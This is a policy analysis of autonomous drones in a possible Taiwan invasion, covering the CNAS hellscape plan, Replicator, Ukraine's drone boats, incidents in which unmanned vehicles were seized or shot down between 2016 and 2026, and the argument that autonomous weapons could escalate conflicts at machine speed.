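Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) give a detailed public version of the hellscape concept in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. They argue that Taiwan should operate the drones itself, because American forces would have to launch from farther away, using more expensive and therefore fewer drones. In their plan, Taiwanese units hide during the opening bombardment and then attack the invasion fleet in four layers.

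| Layer | Distance from shore | Main weapons | What software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, drone boats, unmanned submarines, cruise missiles | Navigates, searches an area and attacks any ship it finds |
| Middle | 40 to 5 km | Mines laid by unmanned vehicles, medium-range attack drones | Follows a set route to lay or replace mines |
| Final run | Under 5 km | FPV drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Completes a drone's dive on a target the operator has marked |
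| Beach | At the shore | FPV drones, bomber drones, armed ground vehicles | Completes the dive, as in the final run |

The weapons in the outer layer need the most autonomy, but they attack any ship they meet, so they don't have to make the hardest judgement, which is telling a troop carrier from a decoy. This wastes weapons. If 40 of a fleet's 200 vessels carried troops, a weapon choosing at random would hit a troop carrier one time in five. It would also attack a neutral ship that strayed into the area.

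Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles, working without satellite navigation, would damage about ten ships, with drones hitting only two or three and missiles the other seven. The drones would also use up the fleet's interceptors, which supports combining cheap drones with expensive missiles rather than relying on drones alone. China has more than 140 major surface warships, so Taiwan would have to repeat such raids many times.

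However, Taiwan would not need to sink the whole fleet at once. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, so its ships would have to cross repeatedly. If a share *q* of the ships is lost on each outward crossing and none is repaired or replaced, the total number of troops landed is 19,000 × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

| Ships lost per crossing | Troops landed on the first crossing | Troops landed on all crossings |
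|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17,100 | 171,000 |
| 20% | 15,200 | 76,000 |
| 30% | 13,300 | 44,000 |
| 50% | 9,500 | 19,000 |

Raising losses from 10% to 30% per crossing cuts the total by about three-quarters. Early damage matters so much because a ship disabled on its first crossing also misses every later one. The real totals would be higher, because China also plans to use civilian ships and airborne troops.

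### Planning for thousands of vehicles

Using many drones creates planning problems, starting with how to divide the targets among them. If 20 drones get through to 20 ships, each should ideally hit a different ship. If they cannot communicate and each picks a ship at random, they will hit only about 13 ships, because some will pick the same one. Hitting 19 of the 20 this way would take about 58 drones, so making up for missing communication with extra drones roughly triples the cost.

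If every drone attacks the first ship it meets, most will attack the same few vessels at the edge of the fleet. A rule programmed before launch can reduce this problem. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that unmanned submarines could let a certain number of ships pass before exploding, as some mines do. If each submarine had a different number, they would spread their attacks through the fleet without communicating.

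The software also has to allow for losses. A drone that stops transmitting may have crashed or may only be jammed, and nearby drones cannot detect the difference. The simplest solution is to assign several drones to each task in advance. If each has a 40% chance of arriving, the chance that at least one of five arrives is 92%. Mines would need replacing throughout the battle, because Chinese crews would keep clearing paths through the minefields. Small unmanned submarines could lay new mines along preprogrammed routes.

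Timing matters because a ship can shoot at only so many drones at once. A landing craft whose guns can stop one drone every ten seconds, for example, would stop all of 20 drones arriving half a minute apart. If the 20 arrived together and took a minute to cross the guns' range, the guns would stop six and 14 would get through. Drones can arrive together without radio contact if each adjusts its speed to meet an agreed time, but one that detours around a Chinese patrol may arrive after the others.

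These methods depend on decisions made before launch. In true swarming, vehicles would instead divide the work among themselves as the battle changed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), this would probably require further advances in AI, communications networks or both.

### Replicator and its successor

The main American attempt to buy such vehicles in quantity was Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced in August 2023. Its goal was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous vehicles, including air and sea vehicles, within 18 to 24 months. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many of them. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), an account by two insiders, puts the cost at about $1 billion over two years.

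Replicator appears to have missed its August 2025 deadline by a wide margin. Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that troops had received hundreds of vehicles. Hicks and Sherman cite a former official who said thousands more were on contract in June 2025. They think the Pentagon may have reached the goal since then, but they left office in January 2025 and say they cannot be sure.

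The vehicles may also be unsuited to the Pacific. The Congressional Research Service questions whether they have enough range and can cope with the weather. A short-range drone is of little use in the Strait unless it is already on Taiwan or on a vessel nearby. Confirmed purchases include the Switchblade 600 attack drone and the Altius-600. Purchases reportedly also include the Dive-LD unmanned submarine.

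The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to Defense One (2026). DAWG received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. Some of the 240-fold increase therefore comes from moving existing programmes into one budget, and spending on drones would rise by less than that. The money has also only been requested, and $350 billion of the Pentagon's total request of $1.5 trillion depends on reconciliation, a legislative route separate from the annual budget process (DefenseScoop, 2026).

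### Taiwan's own drones

Taiwan is even further from having the number of drones it would need. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that it can make only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, though it aims to make 180,000 a year by 2028. Ukraine makes about 200,000 a month. Taiwan's costs are high partly because its manufacturers avoid Chinese parts.

Taiwan also buys American drones. In 2024 the United States approved the sale of 291 Altius 600M-V and 720 Switchblade 300 attack drones, according to FlightGlobal. These 1,011 drones are far fewer than the tens of thousands needed for the hellscape.

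The problem is partly how much Taiwan spends on defence and partly what it buys. President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion, with about NT$900 billion for American systems and only NT$300 billion for weapons made in Taiwan. In 2019 Taiwan moved to buy 66 F-16V fighters for $8.1 billion, enough to buy 270,000 drones at $30,000 each, a high estimate for Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone. Unlike attack drones, the fighters can respond to Chinese aircraft in peacetime, but they are less likely than drones to survive an invasion.

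Pettyjohn and Campbell also find that Taiwan's training concentrates on basic flying, and that its published ideas about drones do not cover unmanned boats or submarines. More drones would not solve this, because their crews also need to know when to launch, which area each group should attack and what to do if headquarters stops responding.

### What Ukraine's drone boats achieved

The best wartime evidence that a weaker force can deny the sea to a stronger navy comes from Ukraine, which had effectively lost its own navy by early 2022. *Swarm at Sea*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, reports that three years later Russia's Black Sea Fleet had lost roughly 40% of its effective capability and was avoiding the western Black Sea.

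Ukraine's main drone boat, the Magura V5, is about 5.5 metres long and sits half a metre above the water, so radar has trouble detecting it. It carries roughly 320 kilograms of explosives more than 740 kilometres and costs $250,000 to $300,000. Within a year of first appearing, these boats had destroyed eight Russian warships and damaged six, causing over $500 million in losses. Even at $300,000 each, Ukraine could have lost more than 1,600 boats before their cost exceeded those losses.

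Missiles also helped the drone boats push back the Russian fleet. Two Neptune missiles struck the cruiser Moskva in April 2022, and the threat of more pushed Russian ships away from the north-western Black Sea. By October 2023 Russia had moved most of its major ships from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk. Magura boats sank the patrol ship Ivanovets and the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov only in early 2024, so those sinkings cannot explain the move. Russia had already withdrawn from waters where it expected to lose ships, as a strategy of denial intends.

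The campaign is weaker evidence for autonomy, because people steered the boats over satellite links, including Starlink, and coordinated the attacks themselves. China would probably open an invasion by attacking satellites and communications networks, so Taiwan's boats would have to find ships on their own, which the Magura boats did not have to do.

Other differences also make Taiwan's task harder:

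- Russian helicopters and combat aircraft greatly reduced the boats' chances of survival in mid-2024. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that China could fly at least 100 fighter sorties over Taiwan every two hours.
- Ukraine had months to wear down the Russian fleet. At 15 knots, an invasion fleet would cross the Strait in about six hours.
- Turkey closed the Bosphorus to warships, so Russia could not replace its losses from other fleets. China could reinforce from its own coast.

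Taiwan has one advantage over Ukraine in that its defenders know roughly where an invasion fleet must go. The fleet has to approach the shore, and few of Taiwan's beaches can take a large landing, whereas Russian ships could retreat and keep firing cruise missiles from farther away. Ukraine has shown that cheap drone boats can make waters too dangerous for a navy to use freely, but not that they can stop a determined landing within hours.

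### What CNAS found in 2024

CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), by Pettyjohn, Campbell and Hannah Dennis, examined whether the lessons of recent wars would apply to Taiwan. The researchers compiled a dataset of countries' attempts to obtain military drones, and of actual transfers, from 1995 to 2023. They then studied how drones performed in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and held a tabletop exercise to develop ways of using them in a war over Taiwan.

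The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) concluded that drones were changing warfare gradually, worked best alongside other weapons such as artillery, and would not win a war over Taiwan on their own. It judged that China would be better placed to use drones than Taiwan or the United States if it invaded at that time, because it had a large and varied fleet and would be fighting close to home. CNAS recommended that the United States buy "good enough" long-range drones, including autonomous ones to attack ships, and consider storing shorter-range drones on Taiwan before a war.

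The case studies are good evidence about drones that people pilot over land, but weaker evidence about autonomous vehicles at sea. The exercise produced ideas for using drones but did not test how well those ideas would work. Other wargames have a similar limitation. TWZ reports on games by the research organisation RAND and the US Air Force in which a large swarm of small drones over the Strait proved decisive. At least one of these games used an imaginary swarm, so it can show why such a swarm would be useful, but not whether anyone can build it.

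Since 2024, Ukraine has put onboard guidance into large numbers of drones to get past jamming, which makes the final dive in the CNAS plan more plausible. Pettyjohn and Campbell have also shifted more of the responsibility to Taiwan, partly because the Trump administration wants allies to do more for their own defence. But China probably still has the advantage, because Replicator had delivered few vehicles by its deadline and Taiwan can make few of its own. *Countering the Swarm* (CNAS, 2025), which drew partly on a US-China wargame, found the United States unprepared to defend its own forces against drones.

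### Would drones deter Beijing?

China can almost certainly build more drones than Taiwan. Hicks and Sherman write that one Chinese company, DJI, had "all but cornered" the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts. CNAS gives a similar warning, noting that Ukraine pioneered new methods of drone warfare but Russia then copied them on a larger scale.

Taiwan has to damage enough of China's ships. It does not need as many drones as China to do this, because building more drones would not give China more landing craft. China's larger number of drones would still matter, because they could search for launchers and shoot down Taiwan's drones.

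An attacker can also use the hellscape's methods. Kallenborn (2023), in *Drone Swarms and Amphibious Operations*, argues that swarms could help forces carry out or defend against a landing. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) finds that Chinese forces could launch swarms against ships from land, sea or air, and that Chinese military researchers study American publications for weaknesses in American drones. The same kind of drone boat that could ram a Chinese troop carrier could also ram a supply ship bound for Taiwan. China would also choose when the war starts, so its drones would be ready while some of Taiwan's were still in storage.

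Secrecy can also weaken deterrence, because a weapon cannot deter Beijing if Beijing doesn't know about it or doesn't believe in it. Hicks and Sherman explain that the Pentagon deliberately publicised Replicator's aim and timetable but hid most details, because China could use them to prepare countermeasures. The announcement did attract attention, and Chinese state television devoted programmes to Replicator. But the initiative was also publicly called "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy" in China, and its late deliveries gave those doubts some support.

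Whether drones deter an invasion depends on how confident Beijing is that they work. Suppose Beijing will invade only if it sees at least a 50% chance of success, and that its chance is 40% if the drones work and 70% if they fail. If Beijing thinks the drones are equally likely to work or fail, it would put its chance of success at 55% and invade. The drones would deter it only if it were more than two-thirds sure that they work.

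Taiwan could demonstrate its drones publicly, but software that works in a demonstration may fail once China has studied it. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that Taiwan compromise by publishing an unclassified version of a review of its drone plans, to show Beijing that Taiwan is prepared to defend its beaches.

Announcing plans too early is also dangerous, because Beijing has a reason to attack before 2028 if it thinks it could win now but not after Taiwan starts making 180,000 drones a year. Xi Jinping has said he expects the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, although Pettyjohn and Campbell treat this as an internal benchmark, not a decision to attack. The danger disappears if Beijing already expects to lose. It is greatest when a government announces a large programme years before delivering it, as the United States did with Replicator. Taiwan could reduce the danger by building a stockpile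 quietly and revealing it once it is large enough to matter.

### When denial reaches the mainland

Most of the vehicles in the CNAS plan would fight within 80 kilometres of Taiwan, so they pose little threat to China's nuclear forces. Larger unmanned combat aircraft pose a greater one. Justin Bronk's essay in Boulanin's 2019 collection explains why air forces want them.

Drones are appealing partly because nobody has to train pilots to fly them. Britain had about 145 Typhoon fighters, but only around 55 were generally available for the front line, partly because pilots needed the others for training. If software flew a fleet of the same size, nearly all the aircraft not under repair could go to war, and a country could replace losses as fast as its factories could build new aircraft.

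Bronk argues that such aircraft must be able to select and attack targets without an operator, because a capable enemy would disrupt their satellite links. A human could still approve each attack whenever the link worked. The necessary technology is not new. In 2005, American X-45 prototypes flying as a group shared sensor data to detect and attack simulated air-defence threats.

In a war over Taiwan, these aircraft could help destroy the air defences that protect the Chinese fleet. But China also relies on ground-based air defences to protect critical sites on the mainland. If American aircraft started destroying those, Beijing could face the use-or-lose pressure that Bronk warns of. The long range that American drones need in the Pacific makes them more useful for denial but also more threatening to China's second-strike force. Taiwan's short-range drones avoid most of this problem.

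Bronk also asks whether shooting down an unmanned aircraft would be less escalatory than killing a pilot, but more likely to happen. If so, unmanned aircraft could make clashes more frequent but individually less dangerous.

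## Unmanned vehicles seized or shot down, 2016 to 2026

Four episodes since 2016, in the air and under water, offer some evidence on Bronk's question. In each, one state seized or destroyed another's unmanned vehicle, or said it had, and the two governments gave conflicting accounts. None started a war, although the last took place during one.

### An American glider in the South China Sea, December 2016

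On 15 December 2016, the American survey ship USNS Bowditch was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines when a Chinese submarine rescue vessel launched a small boat and took one of the gliders. *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016) reports that this happened within 500 yards of the Bowditch and that the Chinese crew ignored radio demands to return the glider.

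The glider measured salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) says that it had just finished a "pre-programmed" survey route in international waters, and calls it a "sovereign immune vessel", a government ship that other states have no right to seize.

China's defence ministry said that its navy had found an unidentified device and examined it to protect passing ships, according to Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016). But the Bowditch's crew was nearby and asking for its glider, so the Chinese crew had good reason to know whose it was. The ministry also objected to American military surveys "within Chinese waters", but Lawfare's *Water Wars* cites an analysis that places the seizure outside even the nine-dash line, which China draws around most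 of the South China Sea.

China returned the glider on 19 December, near where it had seized it. The United States protested but did not retaliate. An American defence official told the Washington Post that the Obama administration was glad to have the glider back and to move on. Senator John McCain and diplomats across Asia thought the American response was weak.

It is still unclear whether the ship's crew or leaders in Beijing decided to take the glider. Some analysts saw the seizure as a warning to President-elect Donald Trump over Taiwan. Zhang Bohai, a security expert in Hong Kong, thought China more likely saw the glider as a threat to its nuclear submarines in the area. Data on the speed of sound in seawater helps a navy predict how far away its sonar can detect submarines, so even an unarmed glider on a fixed route can look like part of a hunt for missile submarines.

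### An RQ-4 over the Strait of Hormuz, June 2019

Early on 20 June 2019, local time, an Iranian missile shot down a US Navy RQ-4A Global Hawk, a large unarmed reconnaissance aircraft worth about $130 million. U.S. Central Command (2019) said that the aircraft was in international airspace over the Strait of Hormuz and called the attack unprovoked. U.S. Air Forces Central Command (2019) added that it had been flying near where Iran's Revolutionary Guards had recently attacked shipping. The Guards said the aircraft had violated Iranian airspace, which the United States denied (Dahlgren, *Iran Downs US Drone*, 2019).

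The next day Trump, by then president, wrote on Twitter that American forces had been ready to strike three Iranian sites. He said he had called off the strikes ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him about 150 people would die, which was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

According to The World (2022), the incident did not start a broader war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's remarks support this. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". But he also cited the expected Iranian deaths, so he might have decided differently if the target had held fewer people. The episode shows restraint, but the loss of an unmanned aircraft still brought two governments within minutes of an attack that could have killed many people.

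Iran may have drawn the same distinction between people and machines. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that Iran chose not to shoot at an American P-8 patrol aircraft flying nearby with 35 people aboard. If that is true, the Global Hawk's lack of a crew made it a more attractive target, which protected the people on the P-8.

### An MQ-9 over the Black Sea, March 2023

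On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles. US European Command said the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it before one struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia's defence ministry denied any contact and said the drone had its transponder off, entered airspace that Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine, and lost control after a sharp manoeuvre.

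Two days later the Pentagon released video from the drone. A fighter releases fuel as it passes. The picture cuts out during another pass, and when the picture returns, one of the drone's propeller blades is bent. The video fits the American account much better than the Russian one, although it does not show the moment of impact.

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the Russian pilot's interception and aggressive flying were intentional, but that he did not yet know whether the collision was.

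The two defence ministers spoke by telephone on 15 March, the day after the collision, and the United States did not retaliate militarily. It continued its drone flights, but CNN reported that it had moved their routes farther from Crimea. Russia gave the pilots awards. In July the US Air Force accused Russian fighters of harassing MQ-9s over Syria and damaging one with a flare. Russia seems to have gained something from the collision and lost little.

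### Two claimed captures near Hormuz, September 2026

By September 2026, the United States and Iran had been at war for more than six months. On 5 September, American forces struck three Iranian oil tankers after the Revolutionary Guards launched ballistic missiles towards two US warships, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM Destroys 3 IRGC Oil Tankers* (2026).

Three days later the Guards said they had "trapped" an American unmanned submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian state media identified it as Anduril's Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre vehicle that can work for up to ten days without returning and costs about $2.5 million. A Pentagon spokesperson said an underwater drone had "malfunctioned more than a day ago" while surveying the area, and that it was an older model that did not collect sensitive data. Anduril confirmed that it had lost a vehicle and called the Dive-LD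 "attritable" (AsiaOne, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Reuters could not verify Iran's claims, and the Pentagon's statement did not address them (Ali and Brock, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

These accounts are compatible. A faulty vehicle could have floated to the surface and drifted until an Iranian boat picked it up. The Guards would then have had a reason to call the recovery a trap, and the Pentagon would have had a reason to stress the fault. Iranian interference could also have caused the malfunction, but neither government has published evidence of that.

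On 27 September the Guards claimed to have captured a second underwater drone, a medium-sized REMUS 600 that can dive to 600 metres. PressTV's *IRGC captures second US underwater drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) attributes the capture to an intelligence and electronic warfare operation. In PressTV's *‘Not just a catch, an intelligence prize’* (2026), a spokesman for the Guards presents the strait as a trap for foreign military equipment. The Iranian state owns PressTV, so both reports give the government's version.

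The United States denied this claim. Central Command said it had "positive control of all of our operational drone assets", according to *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure* (Stephen N R, 2026). The word "operational" might exclude a vehicle that had already failed, but the Pentagon has acknowledged no such loss, so its account of a malfunction covers only the Dive-LD. Other Iranian claims that month were also denied. A US official rejected an Iranian video purporting to show an American Saildrone, an unmanned surface vessel, in flames, according to *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026).

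The United States did not publicly link any attack to the loss of the Dive-LD. A week later, however, it said its forces had destroyed two small Iranian boats whose crews were trying to take a Saildrone. Iranian state media said the vessels were fishing boats and that several fishermen were missing (Toropin, 2026, *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*). The US military has long said that the technology on its Saildrones is commercially available and not sensitive.

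This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that governments react mildly when only a machine is at stake. It is weaker than it looks, because the two countries were already firing on each other's ships and the attack crossed no new threshold. The quiet American response to the loss of the Dive-LD is likewise poor evidence of restraint, because a government already at war has little reason to treat one lost survey vehicle as a separate crisis.

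### Lin-Greenberg's wargame

Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate how having a crew aboard affects retaliation. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, begins with two incidents that come close. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But a second shootdown could have angered Moscow even if the jet had carried no crew.

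*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports an experiment that varied only the type of aircraft. All 28 participants had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or with drones. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five people. The games took place at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard University in autumn 2017 (Lin-Greenberg, 2019, *Game of Drones*).

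Each team played a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

| Plan or concern | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
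|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recovery mission into Katunia | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Diplomacy, threats or a show of force in response to the attack | 4 | 0 |
| Worry that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." After the loss of a crew, by contrast, an Army colonel declared, "The gloves are off." The drone teams still recommended measures such as fighter escorts for later flights, a diplomatic protest or a higher alert level, and one team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again.

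If losing a crew made no difference and three of the seven teams would have planned strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%. However, one of the three planned to attack only forces and facilities that hampered the recovery of the bodies. Only two teams planned strikes against Katunia's military capabilities in general, and by the same reasoning the chance that both would be teams that lost a crew is 1 in 7. Lin-Greenberg does not rely on statistics from the games and treats the games mainly as evidence of how officers reason.

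The games also could not separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of the crew's death. Lin-Greenberg addressed this with a survey of 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. Some read about a drone, and others about a crewed aircraft whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. On average, officers who read about the drone chose milder responses, even compared with those who read that the pilot had been rescued.

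The experiment did not test how civilian leaders or officers from other countries would decide, and no opposing team could exploit a mild response. The drone lost in the experiment was an old model costing about $4 million, and one participant called it "mostly disposable". The drone lost in 2019 cost more than 30 times as much, and the United States prepared the kind of strike that none of the four drone teams recommended.

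Real leaders can also hold back after losing a crew. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed 31 people. The United States sent a large naval force to the region but launched no strike. Leaders probably do respond differently to crewed and unmanned losses, but the difference is smaller than the contrast between zero and three strikes suggests.

### More incidents, each less dangerous

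If attacking a drone is less dangerous, more states may do it. Lin-Greenberg accepts this, and found in another wargame that participants were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they did not expect retaliation. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, shares Sacks's concern that governments that own drones may also use force more readily when it seems less risky. Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, reports that Lin-Greenberg described this in a February 2026 talk as a moral hazard that produces more frequent but generally less intense confrontations.

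The total danger depends on both the number of incidents and the chance that each one leads to serious fighting. In a hypothetical case, a navy flies 100 crewed reconnaissance missions a year near a rival's coast. The rival attacks one of them, with a 5% chance that the attack leads to serious fighting. The navy then switches to drones, flies 1,000 missions a year and loses 5% of them to attacks, so it has 50 incidents a year instead of one. The switch makes serious fighting more likely unless the chance per incident falls to about 0.1% or lower.

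The 0.1% may not stay constant either. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from a state with few drones, because each loss removes a larger share of its ability to watch a rival. A government might ignore the first ten losses and bomb a missile battery after the eleventh, when its rival still expects no response.

Some evidence suggests that militaries send unmanned vehicles on riskier missions than crewed ones. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Central Command Reveals Drone-Boat Presence Inside Iranian Waters* reports that American drone boats were operating well inside Iranian waters in September 2026, where a crew would have been in great danger. But this was wartime, when navies take more risks with crewed ships too.

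None of the first three episodes led to serious fighting, but three cases are too few to show that the risk is low. The usual 95% confidence calculation still allows a chance of up to 63% that an incident leads to serious fighting. The wargame is better evidence that a single loss provokes a milder response. There is much less evidence about the total danger, because no public record shows how many unmanned missions governments run, how many of these they would have run with crews, or how many losses they do not disclose.

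Restraint also weakens deterrence. If the United States does not respond when Russia damages a drone, Russia learns that it can push American reconnaissance away with few consequences. Several drone teams in the wargame worried about this and looked for a response short of a strike. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones have added new "rungs" to the escalation ladder, because a government can now send, threaten or destroy a machine where it once had to choose between a protest and an attack on people. More options make it easier to avoid war in a crisis, provided both sides agree on how serious each one is.

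### When software chose the course

The vehicles in these episodes had little autonomy. People piloted the MQ-9 remotely, operators on the ground supervised the Global Hawk as it flew a planned route, and the glider followed programmed instructions. It is not publicly known how autonomously the Dive-LD was operating before it failed. The drone in Lin-Greenberg's experiment was also a remotely piloted Predator, so participants did not have to consider whether a person had chosen its course.

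Autonomous planning makes that question much harder. Suppose an unmanned submarine turns up two kilometres inside a rival's territorial waters. There are at least five possible explanations:

| Why the vehicle is there | What its government intended | Records that could show this |
|---|---|---|
| Its government ordered the intrusion | To enter the waters | Mission orders, the loaded route |
| The planner found a faster or safer route there | To complete the mission | The planner's goal, limits and decision log |
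| The vehicle misjudged its position | To stay outside | The navigation log, compared with its true position |
| A part or program failed | To stay outside | Fault records |
| An opponent sent it false signals | To stay outside | Recordings of the signals |

The rival cannot tell from the vehicle's position which of these explanations is true. The government that sent the vehicle holds most of the records and has an obvious reason to choose an innocent explanation. If the rival captures the vehicle, it may obtain the logs, but it can then publish them selectively. In 2016 the Pentagon could point to a fixed survey route as evidence of what the glider was for. If the glider had used an autonomous planner, the Pentagon would have had to reveal the goal and limits it had set, which would have helped China predict later missions. If the planner had chosen among routes at random to avoid ambush,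 the glider's own operators could not have said beforehand where it would go.

If autonomous vehicles stray across a border more often than crewed vessels do, a rival can infer less about intent when it finds one on its side. Suppose that 10% of a navy's missions near a border are deliberate intrusions, and that crewed vessels cross the border by mistake on 1% of innocent missions. When the rival finds a crewed vessel on its side, the probability that the intrusion is deliberate is about 92%. If autonomous vehicles cross by mistake on 10% of innocent missions, the probability for them is about 53%.

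Doubt about whether an intrusion was deliberate can help keep the peace. A rival that thinks the intrusion may be a mistake has less reason to treat it as preparation for an attack, and both governments can accept a malfunction as an explanation without losing face. The Pentagon's account of the Dive-LD had a somewhat similar effect, because it did not accuse Iran of an attack and so created no demand for a response.

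But the excuse becomes less useful the more a government uses it. If the navy sees that it can blame the software and triples its deliberate intrusions to 30% of missions, the probability that an intrusion is deliberate rises to 81%. The rival might then start shooting at every vehicle that crosses the line, including those that really are lost.

A government that claims sovereign immunity for an unmanned vehicle also has a weak case for denying responsibility for where it goes. The Pentagon made this claim when it called the glider a sovereign immune vessel, which would give it some of the protection of a warship. Even if nobody ordered the vehicle into the rival's waters, somebody decided to send it without a rule to keep it out, or without testing whether the rule worked, and the rival could fairly call that decision reckless.

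Blame helps to decide who should apologise or pay after an incident, but during a crisis a government mainly needs to know what its rival intends to do next. It can learn a great deal about whether the rival is about to attack from an order to approach a missile submarine base, but almost nothing from a faulty sensor. If the government mistakes a fault for an order, it might disperse its nuclear forces or strike first because of a navigation error.

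The Black Sea collision shows that intent is hard to judge even when people are at the controls. Milley could distinguish the deliberate harassment from the possibly accidental contact because he could reason about what a fighter pilot would want, and few pilots would choose to risk their own aircraft by hitting a propeller. That reasoning would not apply if software had been flying the Su-27. Investigators would have to find out how heavily the software's objective penalised a collision and whether the software had predicted one. Russia might not know the answers, and the United States would have little reason to believe Russia's account.

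Autonomy could also change how the side that loses a vehicle reacts. After Lin-Greenberg's talk, audience members asked whether automation might alter how states see risk and responsibility. His experiment could be adapted to test this by telling half of the teams that a remote pilot had been flying the lost drone, and the other half that its software had chosen a course over Katunia. Teams that thought their own software was at fault might be more willing to let the matter drop. A second version could put participants in Katunia's position and test whether they would believe the American explanation. Whether they believed it would matter more if the drone had been flying towards their missile bases.

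## The RAND wargame and the argument about machine-speed escalation

After Iran shot down a US Global Hawk drone in 2019, Trump had time to change his mind about striking back. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, warn that a clash between autonomous weapons might leave no time to reconsider. Sauer repeated the warning in Boulanin's 2019 collection. RAND explored a similar idea in a wargame in which a crisis between China, Japan and the United States escalated out of control.

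### How two swarms could start fighting by mistake

A weapon that decides for itself can fire sooner than a remotely controlled one, which has to send its operator a picture and wait for an answer. Altmann and Sauer put the communication delay at up to a few seconds and the time for human thought at a few minutes. A military that expects to face autonomous weapons therefore has a reason to take its own operators out of the decision. Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, but that it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete.

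How long a person has to review a decision depends largely on distance. If two swarms start 600 metres apart and each flies towards the other at 30 metres per second, they meet in 10 seconds. If they start 18 kilometres apart, they meet in five minutes, long enough for somebody to look at the video and call headquarters. The argument is therefore strongest for vehicles that operate close together. It is weaker for slow unmanned submarines, although a submerged vehicle may be unable to contact anyone however much time there is.

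The second step is that nobody can test the two sides' software together before a crisis. Each military can test its swarm against copies of itself and guesses about the rival's swarm, but neither will share its code. Rules that are sensible separately can be dangerous in combination, for example if one side programs its drones to approach unknown objects to identify them and the other programs its drones to treat any rapid approach as an attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also lists unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI-powered weapons.

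The third step is a false alarm. Software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a rival drone might malfunction and swerve. In a severe crisis, with swarms close together, the software has a split second to choose between evading and shooting back before it loses its vehicles. If it shoots, the other swarm responds to a real attack.

Early-warning systems also gave false alarms during the Cold War, set off by sunlight reflected off clouds and once by a training tape loaded by accident. Officers had 10 to 30 minutes to check a warning of ballistic missiles, and hours for bombers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) recounts the best-known case. In 1983 the Soviet Oko system showed an incoming American attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the warning and reported a malfunction to his superiors. A drone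 swarm that reacts within a second would leave an officer no time to make that judgment.

### The flash crash and the missing circuit breaker

Finally, Altmann and Sauer argue that no authority could halt the exchange of fire. They compare the fighting with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped to drive down American stock indices and the shares of important companies. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too sharply, stopped the fall from spreading. They worked because every trader on a stock exchange has to obey its rules, whereas no comparable body can order two navies' drones to stop shooting.

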